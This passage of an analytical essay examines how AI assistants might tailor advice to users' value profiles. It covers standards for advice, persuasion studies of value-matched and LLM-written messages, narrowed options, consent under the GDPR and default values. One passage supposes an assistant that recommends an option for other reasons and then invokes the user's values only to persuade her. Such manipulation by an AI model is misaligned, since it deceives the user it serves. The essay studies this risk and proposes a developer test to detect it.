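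The third user values power over people most, and he asks how to deal with a colleague who wants the same promotion. A model told that he strongly values power might suggest withholding information from her. His profile does not include her interests, so considering only his welfare and autonomy is not enough to judge whether that advice is acceptable.

Refusing to help people who value power would be unfair, since they may want to run a department or stand for mayor. Poole and Jahanbakhsh's system matched such users' profiles less well, which they treat as a disparity in how well it represents different people. That complaint is reasonable when the ambition is ordinary. But the model's tendency to hold back also gives crude protection to a colleague whom such a user might harm.

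*Personalisation within bounds* (2023) proposes three tiers of rules for such cases. Model providers must block responses that are very likely illegal, such as threats of violence. Providers or application developers may add further rules, and users can personalize whatever remains. Withholding information from a colleague is usually legal, so under this scheme a company would have to decide whether its assistant may advise it. The company should base the limit on the conduct, whatever value motivates it, so a user who puts caring first and wants to sabotage her sister's rival should get the same answer.

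### Four standards for advice

An assistant could follow what people choose, what they say they value or what they would endorse on reflection. It could also use values only to show which considerations are at stake. These standards lead to different advice for the three users:

| Standard | Wants to be less cautious | Shaped by hardship | Values power |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people choose | More safe options, like those he took before | Safe options | Whatever has advanced him so far |
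| What they say they value | Safe options, unless he edits his profile | Safe options | Whatever raises his standing |
| What they would endorse on reflection | Probably more risk | Depends on whether she would keep the value | Unclear, since he may fully endorse it |
| Values as considerations | The risks, and how to take them gradually | What she could now afford to lose | Ways to advance, and their effects on the colleague |

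Choices are hard to interpret. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticize a common model in which people usually, but not always, pick what they prefer:

P(option) ∝ exp(β × expected utility of the option)

Here β measures how reliably someone picks the option with the higher utility. Suppose a person takes the safer of two options 80% of the time. The odds are 4 to 1, so β times the difference in utility (safer minus riskier) must be ln 4, or about 1.39. These choices alone can't establish whether the person strongly prefers safety but chooses erratically (difference 1.39, β = 1), slightly prefers safety and chooses reliably (difference 0.35, β = 4), or prefers the risk but usually chooses against their own wishes (difference −1.39, β = −1).

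The best reply is that choices, unlike questionnaire answers, require people to give something up, and that adults are entitled to have others take their choices at face value. The ambiguity also does little harm in small, repeated decisions, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves accept this kind of model for narrow tasks such as buying groceries. But the woman has no series of earlier job offers to learn from.

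Her stated values are available without such a record, and they can include ideals she fails to live up to. But a self-description is not an instruction. Someone who rates a portrait of a person who values safety as "very much like me" has not asked for cautious career advice.

A developer could reply by having the assistant explain how it uses the scores and ask the user whether she wants that. If she agreed, the scores would serve as an instruction as well as a description of her. They would then have some authority, but it would come from her request, not from the accuracy of the measurement. General permission given three years ago is still a weak basis for advice about a particular job, so the assistant should ask again when a lot is at stake.

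The third standard would work better than the first two for the man who wants to change. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues connect it with ideal observer theories in ethics and with Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer. Personalization doesn't automatically meet this standard. In *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) say explicitly that they do not claim it leads to outcomes users would endorse on reflection.

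Nobody can observe what the woman would endorse after ideal reflection, so an assistant that claimed to know could use that claim to overrule her. There may not be a single answer, either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that some changes in values make a person neither better informed nor more rational. For example, a new parent who starts to put security first has not discovered that her earlier priorities were mistaken.

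Defenders of the reflective standard can reply that an assistant doesn't have to predict what she would conclude on reflection, because it can help her reflect. If she wrongly believes that the city never rehires former staff, correcting that belief helps her by any of these standards.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a general-purpose assistant should aim to be a good assistant rather than simply try to satisfy preferences. In their view, a good assistant is aware of its ignorance and careful about applying preferences from one context to another. When options are hard to compare, it helps the person make an informed choice without pretending to know which is best. On this view, the woman's security score is a reason for the assistant to look into her pension and the company's funding, but not a reason to recommend one option over another.

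One objection to listing considerations instead of recommending a choice is that selecting which ones to mention also steers the user. Another is that people who ask whether to take an opportunity often want an answer, and a list can feel like an evasion. A conditional recommendation largely answers both objections. The assistant could tell the user to stay in her job if several months without income would be worse for her than missing the opportunity, and otherwise to ask for unpaid leave and go. She can then see how her values affect the advice, and can reject that reasoning.

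For major decisions, this is the best of the four standards, because it leaves the fourth step of the argument to the user. For restaurant suggestions it would be tedious, so the assistant might as well use the scores without comment. The standard also doesn't settle what counts as good assistance, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think society has to decide collectively.

### Persuasion

Poole and Jahanbakhsh warn that responses matched to a person's values are likely to persuade that person more, and that someone who wants to influence users could exploit their value profiles. Psychologists have tested matched messages for decades. Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues (2022), in *Appealing to Motivation to Change Attitudes, Intentions, and Behavior*, combined 702 experiments in which messages appealed to people's goals, needs or values. Matching had an average effect of r = .20, with an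 effect of .17 compared with generic messages and .30 compared with messages that conflicted with people's motives.

An effect of .17 means that a person who reads the matched message has about a 60% chance of ending up more favourable than someone who reads the generic one, where 50% would mean no effect. That is useful to an advertiser, but it falls far short of controlling what people think. The results also varied so much that a new study could plausibly find no benefit, or even harm.

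Part of the apparent benefit of matching messages to their audience may come from avoiding offence. Joyal-Desmarais, Rothman and Snyder (2025), in *Achieving persuasion or avoiding resistance?*, showed 1,101 Americans a liberal, conservative or neutral advertisement for an invented organization that aimed to reduce crime. Compared with the neutral version, the liberal one was predicted to improve moderate liberals' attitudes by 0.07 standard deviations, and the conservative one to worsen them by 1.05. Matched messages were clearly better than neutral ones only for people with strong political views.

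With these figures, tailoring would beat a neutral message only if the sender identified people's politics correctly at least 94% of the time. When a user's priorities are close together, value profiles are far less accurate than that. But the advertisements were openly partisan, and an appeal to achievement is unlikely to offend someone who slightly prefers security. Tailoring to value profiles should therefore require much less accuracy to beat a neutral message.

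Language models can write personalized persuasive messages cheaply. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalized appeals for donations raised more than generic ones in one of two studies, while appeals personalized for the wrong kind of person consistently did worse. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024), people preferred iPhone advertisements that GPT-3 had written for their own personality, for three of the four traits tested. However, participants compared advertisements written for opposite personalities, so they may partly have been rejecting the one that didn't suit them.

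Much larger experiments found very little benefit. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had language models discuss political issues with 76,977 British adults. Giving the models information about the person increased attitude change by 0.43 percentage points. Telling the models to use facts and evidence increased it by 2.29 points compared with a basic instruction to be persuasive. Moral reframing, which presents an issue in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than the basic instruction.

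The two results are compatible, because people can like a message without changing their minds. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites experiments in which a chatbot's style affected trust and empathy without consistently changing how much people donated. Hackenburg's team also personalized on attitudes and demographics, not value profiles. In an earlier study, tailoring to demographics alone had added nothing. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) consider that result a likely lower limit on what AI can do.

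The only direct evidence here on Schwartz's values comes from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their views. *Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values* (Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) found that commenters succeeded more often when the two sides expressed similar values from the start, and when their expressed values converged during the exchange. But someone who is being persuaded may start to express the other side's values, so the convergence could be a result of persuasion as well as a cause.

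Together, these studies suggest that value matching gives at most a modest advantage in a single message or conversation. They don't test an assistant that a user trusts and consults for years, which might have more influence. The danger also depends on how the assistant uses the profile. The woman's values are a reason for the advice if the assistant recommends the young company because she loves novelty. But if it recommends the company for some other reason and then tells her that changing jobs will make her *more* secure, it is using her values only to persuade her. A developer can test for this by generating the advice with different profiles and checking whether the recommendation stays the same while only the arguments change.

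Poole and Jahanbakhsh suggest telling users when a response is tailored to their values. Users have a right to know, but telling them may not protect them much. Matz and colleagues told some participants that an AI had written the advertisements to suit particular personalities, and this did not significantly reduce the effect of the tailoring. The study had 471 participants across three conditions, so it could have missed a modest reduction.

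### Narrower choices

Personalization can also narrow the options people consider. Kirk and colleagues compare this with recommender systems, which learn only from the items they show. If the assistant never suggests a risky option, it never learns whether the user would have liked one, and each safe choice she makes looks like further evidence that she wants safe choices.

The list of lower priorities in the targeted prompt could make this worse, because it could lead the assistant to leave out the reasons for taking the new job when it answers a cautious user.

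If personalized advice narrows the options a user sees, Schwartz's circle suggests a simple remedy. For any major decision, the assistant could include the best option for the value opposite the user's highest one. A cautious user would then always see at least one adventurous option. The evidence for narrowing comes mostly from feeds and recommendations, so it is unclear how large the problem would be for an assistant that people consult about a few big decisions.

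### Sensitive data

A value profile can reveal things that a user would not tell an employer or an insurer. Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation forbids organizations to process personal data that reveal political opinions or religious or philosophical beliefs, unless an exception applies. The obvious exception for an assistant is the user's explicit consent, which she can withdraw at any time.

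The regulation doesn't define philosophical beliefs, and a stimulation score alone probably doesn't reveal any. A tradition score is a harder case, because it reflects attachment to both religious and family customs. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice also ruled that the protection covers data from which sensitive facts can be inferred. A developer in Europe would therefore be wise to ask for explicit consent for the whole profile.

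Poole and Jahanbakhsh go further and argue that using any value profile requires informed, revocable consent, whether the profile comes from a questionnaire or from behaviour. Consent is harder to obtain for inferred values, because users may not realize what a system infers from their messages. *Personalisation within bounds* describes a research system that took "I miss my mum" as a sign that the speaker values benevolence. Kirk and colleagues also found that PRISM-X participants were much less comfortable with psychological profiling than with writing their own instructions.

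Questionnaire scores at least make it simple for users to withdraw. The scores are 19 numbers stored outside the model, and deleting them and the original answers removes the profile. If the system infers values from chats, it can rebuild the profile unless the developer also deletes the chats or stops the inference.

### The cost of one default

Doing without profiles has risks too, because an assistant without information about a user's values still gives advice that favours some values over others. The unmodified model in the steering experiments, for example, was better suited to people who put caring first than to those who put power first. If the woman has no say in which values count, the developer's choices determine this by default.

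According to Kirk and colleagues, earlier alignment work typically relied on feedback from fewer than 100 people, who followed guidelines written by a small number of researchers and developers. They cite a system that gave mainly Western and American answers when asked what a wedding looks like. A user in Ohio might never notice that assumption, but a user in Lagos or Jakarta would have to correct such an assistant repeatedly.

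The best argument for personalization is that a user's questionnaire score, even if it should carry little weight in the advice, should carry more than the preferences of strangers who rated responses for the developer. But these aren't the only two sources of values, since an assistant can also ask the user. The argument also doesn't justify making people fill in a questionnaire to avoid a default based on the raters' preferences. Kirk and colleagues point out that minority users may need the most personalization and so have to do the most work.

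A user who declines to share a profile should still be able to get advice that fits her. The assistant could ask what she would most regret about each choice, use her answer for this decision, and then delete it.
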